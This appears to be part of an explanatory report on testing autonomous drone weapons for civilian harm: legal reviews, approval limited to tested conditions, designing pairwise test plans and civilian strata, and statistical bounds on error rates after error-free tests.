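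Two other parts of the draft could do more for civilians. Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Investigators of the Vincennes shootdown relied on similar recordings. Near misses are especially useful because they reveal errors before anyone dies. The draft also supports wider use of the technology, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of it.

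The same article reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the operational test office's funding by two-thirds. Under the directive, this office already approves test plans for major programmes and helps to arrange monitoring for changes in the environment, and the Senate's draft would add to its duties. If the cut went through, new tests in populated settings would be an obvious thing to drop, since mock towns and role players are expensive.

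The draft was not yet law in early December. The House and Senate each released a version of the bill on December 8. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, calls the House committee's text the final version, while Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that differences remain.

### Legal reviews under Article 36

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, has more than 170 member states. Its Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether using it would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol, but its Department of Defense requires a legal review whenever a military service buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

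Much of the review depends on the rule of distinction, which requires armed forces to always distinguish civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. A weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target is unlawful everywhere. Most weapons pass that test easily, but each attack must also be lawful in its own circumstances, so a soldier can still use a lawful weapon, such as a rifle, unlawfully.

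An autonomous weapon is harder to judge separately from the attack, because the software chooses the target. Nearly everything the invented detector flagged on the plain was a real target, while nearly everything it flagged in the town was a civilian. A reviewer might fairly conclude that the weapon can be directed at military targets on the plain but not in the town. The phrase "in some or all circumstances" allows that conclusion, so she could approve the weapon for the plain alone. But results from the plain alone would give her no basis for finding the problem in the town.

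Article 36 does not prescribe any tests or state when a review expires, and states don't have to publish their reviews. It applies to a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and the ICRC's guidance treats a weapon as new if a state modifies it after an earlier review. It is less clear whether Article 36 requires another review when a state moves an unmodified drone to a town. One could argue that using it there is a new method of warfare, or that the old review no longer applies because it assumed a different normal use. Both arguments are sensible, but a government that wanted to avoid another review could dispute them.

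Other duties in the protocol apply to every attack, whatever the outcome of the review. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A commander who sends a drone into a town without any test results from a similar place will find it hard to show that she met these duties. This gives armed forces a legal reason to test in new settings, even without an explicit requirement to do so.

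### Limits on use among civilians

Governments could also avoid the problem by keeping autonomous weapons out of populated places. The ICRC has recommended such limits, for example using the weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and some governments support its recommendations. The Congressional Research Service notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups are calling for regulation or a ban.

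Others prefer to apply existing law case by case. In 2023 the government experts who discuss these weapons in Geneva agreed on a compromise under which states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. The phrase "when necessary" lets each government decide whether an operation in a town requires such limits. The group's mandate ran until the review conference of its parent treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, in November 2026. No treaty specific to autonomous weapons is in force.

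A rule against use among civilians would not remove the need for testing, because someone would still have to establish that an area was empty of civilians, often with the same kinds of sensor. In the mountain searches described earlier, a detector found only about half of the people at new locations. Under such a rule, failing to detect civilians would become the most important error to test for.

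### Approval by domain for road vehicles

Regulators of automated cars have gone further in tying approval to particular conditions. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, at first covered systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Like weapons testers, the regulators began with a setting that had nobody on foot, but they did not extend the approval to streets with pedestrians. A later amendment raised the top speed to 130 kilometres an hour for cars that meet further requirements.

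In California, a company that wants to offer driverless rides has to declare an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which its cars will drive, including roads, speeds and weather. The company must also certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside that domain. Before testing on public roads, it has to test under controlled conditions that resemble the domain as closely as practicable. It needs approval from the state's motor vehicle department to add areas. In November 2025, the department approved a much larger area for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet.

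US federal law has no comparable step. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator mostly acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 robotaxis because they could drive past school buses that had stopped for children. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded about 20 such cases, some after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them.

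Waymo had published crash rates well below those of human drivers, but an overall crash rate is little evidence of how its cars behave around a stopped school bus. A domain defined by roads, speeds and weather can include stopped school buses even if nobody has thoroughly tested how the cars respond to them. The district found the problem because cameras on its buses recorded each illegal pass, whether or not anyone was hurt, but towns in a war zone have no equivalent system.

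The US directive contains something similar to a domain. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander intends, or else stop or seek further input from an operator. But the commander sets these limits for each mission, and they need not match the test conditions. A drone could stay inside its assigned area and still be over a market unlike anything in its test set.

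The directive is broader than the road rules in one respect, because a change in expected countermeasures can require a new review. Other drivers seldom try to deceive a robotaxi, but in a contested town the opponent's tactics may change within a week while the roads, weather and civilians stay the same. Earlier test results may then no longer apply.

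## Choosing the test cases

When the rules call for a "realistic" environment, testers still have to decide what goes into it. They can do this in five steps: describe the intended use, list the ways it could harm civilians, turn that list into factors with a few levels each, decide which groups of cases need their own error rate, and collect scenes for each group. This section applies the steps to the drone from earlier sections, now meant for a market town where the enemy holds some buildings, smoke drifts through the streets and radio links fail.

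### From the intended use to a list of factors

UNIDIR's fictional war scenarios are a useful starting point because each describes a whole situation. In one, soldiers have to take three adjacent apartment buildings from enemy infantry. Smoke from an earlier strike blurs the view, and residents still move about unpredictably. In the adverse version, civilians are on the lower floors, and the weapon's effects could reach a clinic and a market.

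Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest two ways to use such a scenario. A team can take an existing system and ask what it could lawfully do there, or start from the intended use and work out what a system would need to be able to do. The second way is better for designing a test set, because the cases then come from the town rather than from what the drone already does well. By design, the scenarios omit technical details such as the type of sensor, so testers have to add their own. According to the user guide, they should mark every addition as theirs.

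Nobody can list everything that might happen in a town. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* makes the same point about driving: *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) asks that the test cases at least cover all the essential scenarios in the declared domain. For a weapon, a scenario is essential if a civilian could die in it. So the next step is to list how that could happen:

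- The drone mistakes a farmer's hoe for a rifle. Poor light and great height make this more likely.
- It overlooks a family sheltering behind a wall next to a military truck.
- It labels everyone correctly but marks the truck as a target while a crowd is passing.
- It loses its radio link after an operator has approved a target, and a bus then pulls up beside the target.

Engineers can choose test cases using system-theoretic process analysis, a formal method for finding "unsafe control actions", which are things a controller does or fails to do that lead to harm. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses it to derive the smallest set of test scenarios for a car. The Department of Defense recommends the method in its testing guidebook.

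Each item on the list suggests conditions the test should vary. The guidebook names many candidates, including at least nine for weather alone, and estimates that their combinations could easily run to billions or trillions. It also warns against defining variables at too high or too low a level. "Populated" is too coarse because it covers both a village at harvest and a city at night, while the colour of every awning is too fine. A reasonable rule is to keep a condition only if someone can explain how it might change the risk to civilians.

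### Eight factors and 20 cases

Suppose that the testers settle on eight factors.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Terrain | Fields at the edge of town, village road, market street, apartment blocks |
| Light | Day, dusk, night |
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog |
| Civilian density | One or two people, a few, many, a crowd |
| Civilian activity | Walking, working with long tools, fleeing, sheltering, standing near fighters |
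| Concealment | In the open, half hidden, mostly hidden |
| Altitude | Low, medium, high |
| Sensor degradation | None, mild, severe |

These make 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 19,440 combinations. At five minutes per flight, one drone would have to fly day and night for more than two months to try each once.

Software testers have long had the same problem. They usually choose tests that cover every combination of settings within each small group of factors, rather than every combination of all the factors together. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give a small example with two operating systems, two processors and two internet protocols. These can be combined in eight ways, but four tests are enough to include every pair of settings: Windows with Intel and IPv4, Windows with AMD and IPv6, Linux with Intel and IPv6, and Linux with AMD and IPv4. A table of tests like this is called a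 covering array.

The eight factors for the town have 341 pairs of levels, such as "dusk and fog" or "fleeing and half hidden". Each test case includes 28 pairs, one for each combination of two factors. Civilian activity and terrain have the most levels, five and four, which form 20 pairs. A case can include only one of these 20, so the testers need at least 20 cases to cover them all.

In this example, 20 cases are also enough. In one such plan, people work with long tools in these four:

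| Terrain | Density | Light | Weather | Concealment | Altitude | Sensor degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | A few | Night | Rain | In the open | Medium | Mild |
| Village road | Many | Day | Fog | Mostly hidden | Low | Severe |
| Market street | A crowd | Dusk | Clear | Half hidden | High | Mild |
| Apartment blocks | One or two | Night | Clear | In the open | Low | None |

A plan can also contain impossible cases, which the testers have to rule out first. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which constraints reduce 36 combinations to 34. In the town, the lowest level of civilian density is "one or two people" because, if it were "nobody", 4,860 of the 19,440 combinations would specify an activity with no one to carry it out.

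Counting pairs also makes it possible to measure how much of the town an open-field test leaves out. Suppose testers film one person walking across a field in every combination of light, weather, concealment, altitude and sensor degradation. That takes 243 cases, yet they include only 138 of the 341 pairs, while the 20 cases above include them all. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines a measure for such gaps:

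missing share = combinations that occur in use but not in the other data / combinations that occur in use

If all 341 pairs occur in the town, the missing share for the field test is 203 / 341, or about 60%. The measure was designed to compare training data with data from use, but the arithmetic is the same for a test set. In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) applied coverage measures to predicting how well a model trained on one data set will do on another. *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, a joint project of the US standards institute NIST and Virginia Tech, offers a tool for exploring a data set's coverage, so testers don't have to count by hand.

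### What pairwise tests miss

None of the four cases in the table shows a person working with a long tool, half hidden, in daylight. This is a common sight in a farming town, but the plan leaves it out even though it covers every pair of levels. Activity, light and concealment have 45 combinations, and 20 cases can include at most 20 of them. Across all eight factors there are 2,360 combinations of three levels, and 20 cases can include at most 1,120.

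How much this matters depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a failure. For ordinary software the number is small. NIST reports that in multiple studies, tests of all combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing found, though it adds that this is not guaranteed. Kuhn and colleagues had not yet seen a fault that needed seven. Testing the town this way would take at least 240 cases for combinations of four factors and at least 2,160 for combinations of six, which is feasible in a simulator but not with role players.

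It is also unclear whether the advice holds for software that learns from examples. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that many faults in traditional software are deterministic, so a test finds them if the right combination appears once, but a learned model's behaviour depends on how often combinations appeared in its training data. Their pilot study found that adding more data may not correct the effects of an imbalance in those combinations. A detector might therefore miss a half-hidden farmer one time in ten, and a test with only one such farmer would probably not reveal the problem. Testers can use a covering array to choose which situations to include, but they still need many different people in each.

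*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) measured what pairwise tests miss in models that answer questions about pictures. It degraded the pictures (for example with blur or noise) and the questions (for example with typing errors), first separately and then together in 400 combinations per question. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, failed in at least one combination on 26–29% of the questions they had answered correctly under every separate change. Fewer than 0.6% of the individual answers under combined changes were wrong, so a pooled error rate would have hidden the problem.

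The researchers then compared ways of choosing 25 combinations to try on each question:

| How the 25 combinations were chosen | Share of vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| At random | 43–44% |
| To cover every pair | 53–57% |
| Harshest changes first | 65–68% |
| In an order learned from other models' failures | 80% |

Pairwise coverage did better than random selection but worse than starting with the harshest conditions. Testing only the harshest conditions would also miss failures, since 11–14% of the questions that passed all 25 maximum-strength combinations failed in a milder one. Answering questions about pictures is a different task from finding people, so the percentages will not apply to a drone. But the result is a good reason to treat pairwise coverage as a minimum, and to use failures of older detectors when choosing cases for a new one.

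A sensible plan for the town would therefore start with the 20 cases and add to them. It could cover every three-way combination of settings for the factors most closely tied to harm, such as activity, density, concealment and light, which takes at least 60 cases. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* also limits its higher coverage to influential factors. It also tests both ends of each range. If "medium altitude" means 60 to 120 metres, the drone should fly at 60 and at 120, because a detector that works at 90 may fail at either.

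### The civilians in the scenes

The factors describe situations, while the strata are the groups whose error rates the testers will report separately. It would be hopeless to report 19,440 error rates, and most would mean little. The strata should instead follow from the list of harms:

| Stratum | Scenes to include | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Alone, with adults, playing, hiding | The detector misses them because they cover fewer pixels than adults |
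| People fleeing | Running in groups, carrying bags or other people | The software reads fast movement as an attack |
| People carrying tools | Hoes, poles, pipes, tripods | The software labels the tool as a weapon |
| Civilians near fighters | Passing a checkpoint, living on the floor below | The software treats the whole group as fighters, or marks a fighter without regard to the family |
| Partly hidden people | Behind walls, under awnings, in vehicles | The detector misses them |
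| Armed civilians | Bank guards, shopkeepers, hunters | The image alone can't settle their status |
| Medical and aid workers | Ambulances, convoys, stretcher parties | The software takes a convoy for a military unit |

People carrying tools, armed civilians and aid convoys are all hard negatives. Wounded or surrendering fighters also need their own stratum, although they are not civilians.

Several of these cases appear in the UNIDIR scenarios. In a forest at nightfall, sensors detect a group on a narrow trail carrying long objects that are too far away to identify. On a road with steady civilian traffic, armed people may be impossible to tell from civilians. In a third scenario, a sniper fires from a building in a town while some residents leave and others stay. Persi Paoli and colleagues also ask whether the developers trained the system on locally relevant data. Their example is the red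 cross and the red crescent, which mark medical services in different countries. Testing with only one emblem could miss a failure to recognise the other.

Strata can overlap. A girl who runs from an explosion and ducks behind a wall belongs to three, so testers should tag each person with every stratum that applies. Alternatively, they could make age a ninth factor with two levels, child and adult. That would double the number of combinations to 38,880, but the minimum number of test cases needed to cover every pair of levels would still be at least 20.

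To fill the strata, the testers place these people in the situations from the plan. The market street at dusk might contain a crowd of 60, including ten children, eight people with poles or hoes, and a guard outside the bank. The testers then repeat the situation in other streets with other people. Fifty frames of the same farmer count as one farmer. The number of different people each stratum needs is a separate statistical question.

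The test set should keep three parts separate: a sample of scenes in roughly the proportions found in the town, the cases from the plan, and cases added because they looked difficult. Only the first part gives a direct estimate of the overall error rate in the town. The plan, for example, includes fog as often as its arithmetic requires, regardless of how often the town has fog.

### Scenes with and without bystanders

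A drone may perform worse in crowded streets because of the crowds, or because those streets also tend to have more shade, awnings and parked vans. Testers can separate these causes by filming the same scene with and without bystanders, keeping everything else the same. REBAR varied the density of bystanders and their distance from the target, but comparing averages over many runs shows less than comparing matched scenes one by one.

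Suppose testers make 100 such pairs around a missile launcher, a lawful target that the drone should not attack whenever civilians are close (all numbers are invented).

| | Marks the launcher with bystanders | Holds back with bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Marks the launcher without bystanders | 55 | 35 |
| Holds back without bystanders | 5 | 5 |

The drone marks the launcher in 90 empty scenes and 60 populated ones, which suggests some caution, but the pairs show that bystanders made it hold back in only 35 scenes. In 55 it marked the launcher with or without bystanders, and testers have to find out whether it failed to detect the people or detected them and marked the launcher anyway. In five, strangely, it marked the launcher only when bystanders were present. It may have classified one of them as a soldier, which made the launcher look more like a target. Comparing averages from different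 streets would not have revealed these five cases.

The same approach works for hard negatives. A role player can walk down a street with empty hands, then with a hoe, then with a replica rifle. If the software labels him a target with both the hoe and the rifle but not with empty hands, the long object probably caused the error. Wan and Wang tested matched versions of the same picture and question, which let them identify failures that appeared only when two harmless changes were combined.

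The two versions in an outdoor pair never match exactly, because the sun moves and a van may park in the way between recordings. Filming the populated version first in half of the pairs prevents these changes from always favouring the same version.

### Holding out whole places

Brown and colleagues advise that an evaluator independent of the developer should hold test data that the developer has never seen. This is not enough if, for example, the test data are a random fifth of the pictures filmed in one town, because the software will have trained on the same streets, stalls and even people, filmed seconds before or after the test pictures. This kind of overlap seems to have inflated the scores on the thermal drone images that Venkat and Anjali examined.

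The safer method is to use all the footage from a given place for only one purpose. With footage from six towns, a team might use three for training and one for choosing the decision threshold, and keep two for the test. Two test towns are better than one because they give some idea of how much results vary from place to place. The team should also make sure that role players, clothes and vehicles in the test footage don't appear in the rest, or the software may recognise a jacket it has learned to associate with "civilian".

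A test town becomes less useful the more it is used. Brown and colleagues describe a cycle in which the evaluator reports the results, the developer updates the model, and the evaluator tests it again until the performance is good enough. After several rounds the developer will have tuned the model to the test towns, even without seeing any pictures of them. The evaluator can guard against this by keeping one town in reserve for the final test and giving the developer error rates by stratum instead of individual failures. Withholding individual failures slows repairs, so it makes sense to give detailed feedback on some towns and none on the reserve.

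### Smoke, lost links and deception

So far the plan mostly covers a populated town. To cover a contested one, the testers have to add conditions that an opponent causes or exploits, such as smoke, and keep civilians in those scenes. Testing smoke on an empty range and crowds in clear air would not show whether the drone can detect a child through smoke.

The UNIDIR scenarios include three versions of electronic interference: almost none, a confirmed effect on the drone's links, and an intermittent one. The intermittent version deserves its own test. The drone can follow a simple rule to break off when a link fails completely, but if the link comes and goes, it may act on an approval that the operator has since tried to withdraw.

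Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend starting from baseline conditions and adding complications step by step, with a record of each change. For the town this could mean:

1. Run the scene in clear air with a working link.
2. Add smoke, in light and heavy amounts.
3. Clear the smoke and cut the link at different moments: before the drone detects anyone, after it labels a target, and after the operator has approved an attack.
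4. Degrade the camera or the navigation signal.
5. Combine these conditions.

The first four steps make it easier to see what caused a failure. The fifth is necessary because, as Wan and Wang found, a system can withstand each change alone but fail when they occur together. In every step, the testers should record which civilians the system missed, which it labelled as targets, and whether it stopped when it no longer had enough information. The UNIDIR questions include this last point, namely how a system detects that its performance has got worse and what it does then.

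Testing against deception requires people who think like an opponent. An independent team can play the enemy, using realistic means to try to make the system miss fighters or treat civilians as fighters. The results belong in a separate part of the test report, since they depend on how inventive the team was, and a real opponent will change tactics. Commanders need to know how much more often the system endangers civilians under deception, but the details of which deceptions worked can stay with the few people who have to fix the system.

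Civilian industry has many test methods but little experience with opponents. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, argue that methods proven in cars and factories are relevant to defence but still need validation in contested conditions. This seems right, though they have an interest in the argument because they work for a German research institute that offers its own tools for this.

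Testers can also use simulation to search for failures automatically. A program creates a scene, runs the drone's software on it and measures how close the software came to a mistake, for instance by how near a civilian's target score was to the threshold. It then slightly changes the light, the distance or the position of a wall, keeps the changes that moved the score closer to the threshold, and repeats this thousands of times. Such a search can find dangerous combinations that nobody put on the list. Because the search steers toward errors, finding 300 in 10,000 scenes does not mean that the software's error rate is 3%. The errors it finds are candidates for the test set, and testers should run each scene again to see whether the error recurs. When Wan and Wang did this with their archived failures, about 90% recurred.

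### Footage, role players and simulation

No single source of scenes can supply everything in the plan.

| Source | What it can establish | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Real footage of the town | What people there wear and carry, and how often each situation occurs | The true status of many of the people, or performance in rare situations |
| Role players in a mock town | Errors on real bodies seen by the real sensor, with known roles and matched pairs | How people behave in mortal fear, or how common a situation is |
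| Simulation | Effects of thousands of combinations, exact pairs, and scenes too dangerous to stage | The error rate on real people |
| A real drone with simulated targets | How the whole system reacts, including delays and the operator | Whether the camera would recognise those targets |

Real footage from earlier operations has a hidden bias. Drones mostly film places that somebody found suspicious, so ordinary streets on ordinary days will be scarce. Footage from routine flights at random times gives a better idea of, for example, how many people carry long tools at harvest.

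Role players are the best source for most of the strata above, but they are expensive and there are few of them. They also know they are safe, so someone acting out an escape may run upright in a straight line when a frightened person would crouch, stop or turn back. Survivors and aid workers could advise on how frightened people move. Children can take part only in harmless tests with an unarmed drone, and the violent scenes have to be simulated.

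According to the guidebook, methods that examine many circumstances do so by simplifying, while the most accurate tests are too slow and expensive to examine many. It therefore recommends alternating between them. Testers first run large batches of simulations on a single part of the system, such as the detector and its camera, and use the results to choose a few informative conditions for tests with real equipment. If the simulated and real results differ, the simulation is usually based on a wrong assumption, and the testers should correct the assumption and run the batch again.

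For the town, the testers could stage the 20 cases with role players and build the same 20 in the simulator. If the simulated detector mislabels 4% of people with tools and the real one mislabels 15%, the simulator's figures for that stratum are unreliable, however many scenes it ran. The simulator may still help identify which conditions increase the errors.

The guidebook also advises against spending money on tests whose outcome is already known, such as those in conditions where the software easily succeeds or is sure to fail. This is sensible when the aim is to learn about the system, but the remaining cases are then a poor basis for estimating an overall error rate.

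### Assigning civilian status

In staged and simulated scenes, each person's role is known, but with real footage someone has to judge who is a civilian. The UNIDIR scenarios do not settle such cases and leave all legal conclusions to their users. However, they include repeated questions about whether a system respects the presumption that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, and the people labelling the footage should apply the same presumption.

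Testers could give each person in an image two labels. The first records what the image shows, such as "adult, long object, walking". The second records the person's status (civilian, fighter, surrendering or unclear) and the evidence for it. Three people could assign the second label independently: a military lawyer, an analyst with access to other intelligence, and someone who knows the area and can recognise a local guard's uniform or an irrigation pipe. None of them should see the system's answer first, because it might sway them. Status can change within a minute, so the second label also needs a time.

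The three labellers will sometimes disagree, and a majority vote would hide the disagreement. It is better to keep all three answers and their reasons, and to calculate the error rate in more than one way. Suppose the footage shows 200 armed people. The labellers agree that 120 are fighters and 50 are civilians, and they disagree about 30. The system labels 10 of the 50 civilians and 24 of the 30 disputed people as targets. If the testers leave out the disputed cases, the error rate on armed civilians is 20%. If they presume that the disputed people are civilians, it is 34 out of 80, or 42.5%. A report that gave only the first figure would leave out the people whom careful labellers could not agree on, most of whom the system labelled as targets.

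If three people with time and outside information can't agree on who someone is, a drone is unlikely to be able to tell from a few seconds of video, even with more training pictures. Testers can record that kind of case as one the system should not decide, and check that it doesn't.

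## How many cases are enough, and when to test again

A test set can include every kind of case in the plan and still have too few people of each kind. As an earlier example showed, a detector that mislabels one civilian in five can still get ten right by luck. So when a test finds no errors, testers need to work out how high the true error rate could still be.

### The rule of three

If a system mislabels a share p of people, and the n test cases are independent of each other, its chance of making no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians stop treating a value of p as plausible once this chance falls below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest plausible error rate, the 95% upper bound:

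upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

| People tested, with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For ten people the shortcut gives 30% instead of 26%, but above about 30 people the two nearly agree.

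Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this calculation to tests that try to get harmful answers out of AI models. Of the eight test suites Kaur examined, seven are large enough to show a rate below 1%, but none could show a rate below 0.1%, since the largest has only 2,100 questions. Kaur wants developers to publish the upper bound instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful output. A weapons tester could likewise report "no errors on ten armed civilians, so the rate could be as high as 26%".

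These numbers apply to each stratum separately. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators already apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and it also works for subgroups by age or sex. If 3,000 civilians pass a drone without an error and ten of them are aid workers, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.1% for civilians on average and 26% for aid workers.

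A test can also allow a few errors if it includes more people. One error in 473 people, or three in 773, supports the same 1% bound as none in 299. These larger tests are less likely to fail a good system by chance. A drone that mislabels one person in 1,000 would fail the 299-person test about a quarter of the time, but the 773-person test less than 1% of the time.

### Frames, people and towns

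Video can make a test set look much larger than it is. Suppose 3,000 frames show 12 people, with 250 frames of each. If the software labels a woman with an umbrella correctly in one frame, it will very probably do so in the next, so the second frame adds little. A common correction is

effective number of cases = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per person, and ρ is the within-person correlation. ρ is 0 if two frames of the same person are no more likely to have the same outcome than frames of different people, and 1 if all frames of a person have the same outcome. At a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to 3,000 / 125.5, or about 24 independent cases. Filming the same 12 people for another week would not help, because the formula never gives more than 12 / 0.5 = 24.

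A correlation of 0.5 is not unusually high. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of language models on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The measured correlation between questions on the same rule was about 0.9, so the whole test gave about as much information as 130 independent questions. Accounting for this raised the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

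In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) give a medical example in which 600 stretches of brain recording from 30 people provide about as much information as 48 independent cases. They consider it usually safer to count the people, because the correlation between recordings from the same person is rarely known precisely. If a system makes no errors on 3,000 frames showing twelve people, counting people gives an upper bound of 22% on its error rate, while treating the frames as independent gives 0.1%.

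Counting people is especially sensible after a clean result, because testers can't estimate how strongly errors cluster without seeing any. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a standard method that widens the margin of error when cases in the same group tend to go wrong together. But if every case is correct, its formula gives a margin of zero, even for two people. In the simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that represented the groups gave reliable intervals for grouped questions at every sample size tried. Kaur also warns against putting an effective number such as 24 into the exact formula for the upper bound, because that formula requires a count of truly independent cases.

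The natural unit for testing a weapon is an encounter, in which one person passes through the drone's view once. Testers should judge each encounter by the rule the weapon would use to attack. Suppose the drone attacks anyone it labels a target in ten consecutive frames. If it wrongly labels a guard a target in ten consecutive frames out of 250, testers should count that as one error, not 4% of one.

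Errors and cases also have to be counted in the same unit. Kaur describes a report in which the AI company Anthropic counted four harmful results among 328 questions, although it had collected five answers to each question. Readers can calculate the error rate per question but not the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience.

People in the same town are not fully independent cases either, because they share crops, clothing, streets and weather. Testing on three thousand of them can support a claim of a low error rate for that town in that season. For a claim about towns the drone has never visited, the number of cases is the number of towns tested. Baygin and colleagues make the same point about software trained on data from two hospitals and tested on a third. Repeating the test so that each of the three hospitals is left out once is valuable, but it can't show precisely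 how the software would perform in hospitals in general.

### A limit for each stratum

An acceptance rule sets in advance the results a system needs for approval. For civilians, the upper bound in every stratum should be below a fixed limit, because a limit on the average would let good results on shoppers make up for bad results on farmers.

The number of strata matters if officials can approve them one at a time. The previous section lists eight, including wounded or surrendering fighters. Suppose the drone's true error rate is exactly 1% in all eight, and a stratum passes if the drone makes no errors on 299 people. The chance that at least one stratum passes by luck is about one in three. To bring this chance below 5%, testers can divide the 5% by eight and test each stratum at the 0.625% significance level. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* presents a formula for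 error-free results that works at any such level. Here it gives 505 people per stratum, or about 4,000 in all if nobody counts towards two strata.

This correction is unnecessary if a system must pass in every stratum to be approved. A system with one bad stratum would have to pass there, and the chance of that is already below 5%.

The table shows invented results for four of the strata, with a limit of 1% and the stricter level.

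| Stratum | People tested | Labelled as targets | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 600 | 0 | 0.8% | Passed |
| People fleeing | 600 | 1 | 1.2% | Not shown to be safe |
| People carrying tools | 600 | 30 | 7.7% | Failed |
| Medical and aid workers | 40 | 0 | 12% | Hardly tested |

The drone needs repair before it goes near people carrying tools. It needs more testing for aid workers, and a larger test might be enough for people who are fleeing. The testers should decide the size of that test beforehand, because a developer who can retest until the result is good will eventually get a good result by chance.

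A pooled error rate can hide a failed stratum, so the summary of a test report should give the error rate in the worst stratum, its upper bound and the stratum's size. When strata are small, the worst result is partly due to chance. If eight strata have 20 people each and a true error rate of 5%, the worst observed rate will be 10% or more about nine times out of ten.

The share of civilians that a system misses needs its own limit. Venkat and Anjali's mountain detector missed about half of the people at new locations, so a 1% limit would rule out any system like it. If no system passes, officials would do better to keep the limit and stop relying on the drone to find civilians, using it only where other evidence shows that none are present.

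### Approving only what passed

In its guidebook, the Department of Defense compares task-based certification to how trainees earn qualifications step by step. A system can go into service for some tasks while officials withhold certification for those where its trustworthiness is unproven. This avoids an all-or-nothing decision, which would pressure officials to approve a system that is mostly good.

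However, a commander who can choose the place, hour and season cannot choose who walks down the street. Approving the drone for use around children but not farmers would be meaningless in a village where both use the same road. Approval must be limited to conditions in which everyone likely to be present belongs to a stratum that passed. Given the results in the table, officials might approve the drone for a fenced depot at night, after tests on the few people who work there, but not for the market.

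Someone also has to enforce the conditions. A limit on area or time of day can go into the drone's software, but a condition such as "not during the harvest" depends on a person who knows when the harvest starts.

### Who sets the tolerable rate

A drone that assesses more people makes more mistakes at the same error rate, so whoever sets the acceptable error rate should know how many people the drone will assess and what happens after it labels someone as a target.

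Kaur shows how to derive a sample size from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that a drone mislabels 1% of farmers or 0.5%, and considers approving the worse drone 100 times as bad as delaying the better one. Approval then makes sense only once the odds that it is the worse drone have fallen to 1 to 100, which takes 915 cases without an error. If the official considers it only ten times as bad, 458 are enough. The official has to supply this ratio, and so must state a view on what a civilian's life is worth compared with a month's delay.

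Human performance is another possible standard. The Department of Defense recommends comparing autonomous systems with trained operators but warns that relevant standards for people may not exist. A standard for mistakes about civilians would have to come from soldiers judging the same scenes under similar pressure.

The guidebook advises developers to document the risk tolerance before deployment. Setting it before the test would be better, since officials who have already seen a result of 1.2% may then judge 1.5% acceptable because the system would pass. The developer shouldn't set the limit, because it gains from approval and errors harm civilians. A senior official who is responsible for the weapon's use could set it with legal advice and publish at least the principle behind it.

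### When to test again

US rules call for a new review when a weapon's environment differs "substantially" from the approved one, but don't define the word. Testers can make this standard more concrete by listing the changes that should trigger a new test.

| What changes | Why earlier results may no longer apply | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| Place or season | People wear and carry different things, and the light and background differ | Current footage of people there, especially those carrying long objects |
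| Civilian behaviour | People flee, queue for aid or arm themselves against looters | The strata that have grown |
| Sensor or flying height | People cover fewer pixels or look different | The same scenes with the old and new equipment |
| Software, after retraining | Gains on some cases can come with losses on others | Every stratum, including those that passed easily |
| The opponent's tactics | Fighters look more like civilians, or the images get worse | Staged deception, and civilians who resemble the disguised fighters |
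| The task | Operators find new uses for the system | The full list of possible harms |

Changes of task are easy to overlook. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings. Operators learned to use it against moving vehicles, and the crews could adapt their methods and judge the results. If an autonomous system gets a new task, testers have to find out whether the system itself can adapt.

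A system should be tested again after retraining, even when the new version scores better overall. The guidebook describes how software that keeps learning in service can forget rare but important situations if they seldom occur in its new data. Something similar could happen to a drone retrained on recent combat footage, which may contain thousands of vehicles but no ambulances.

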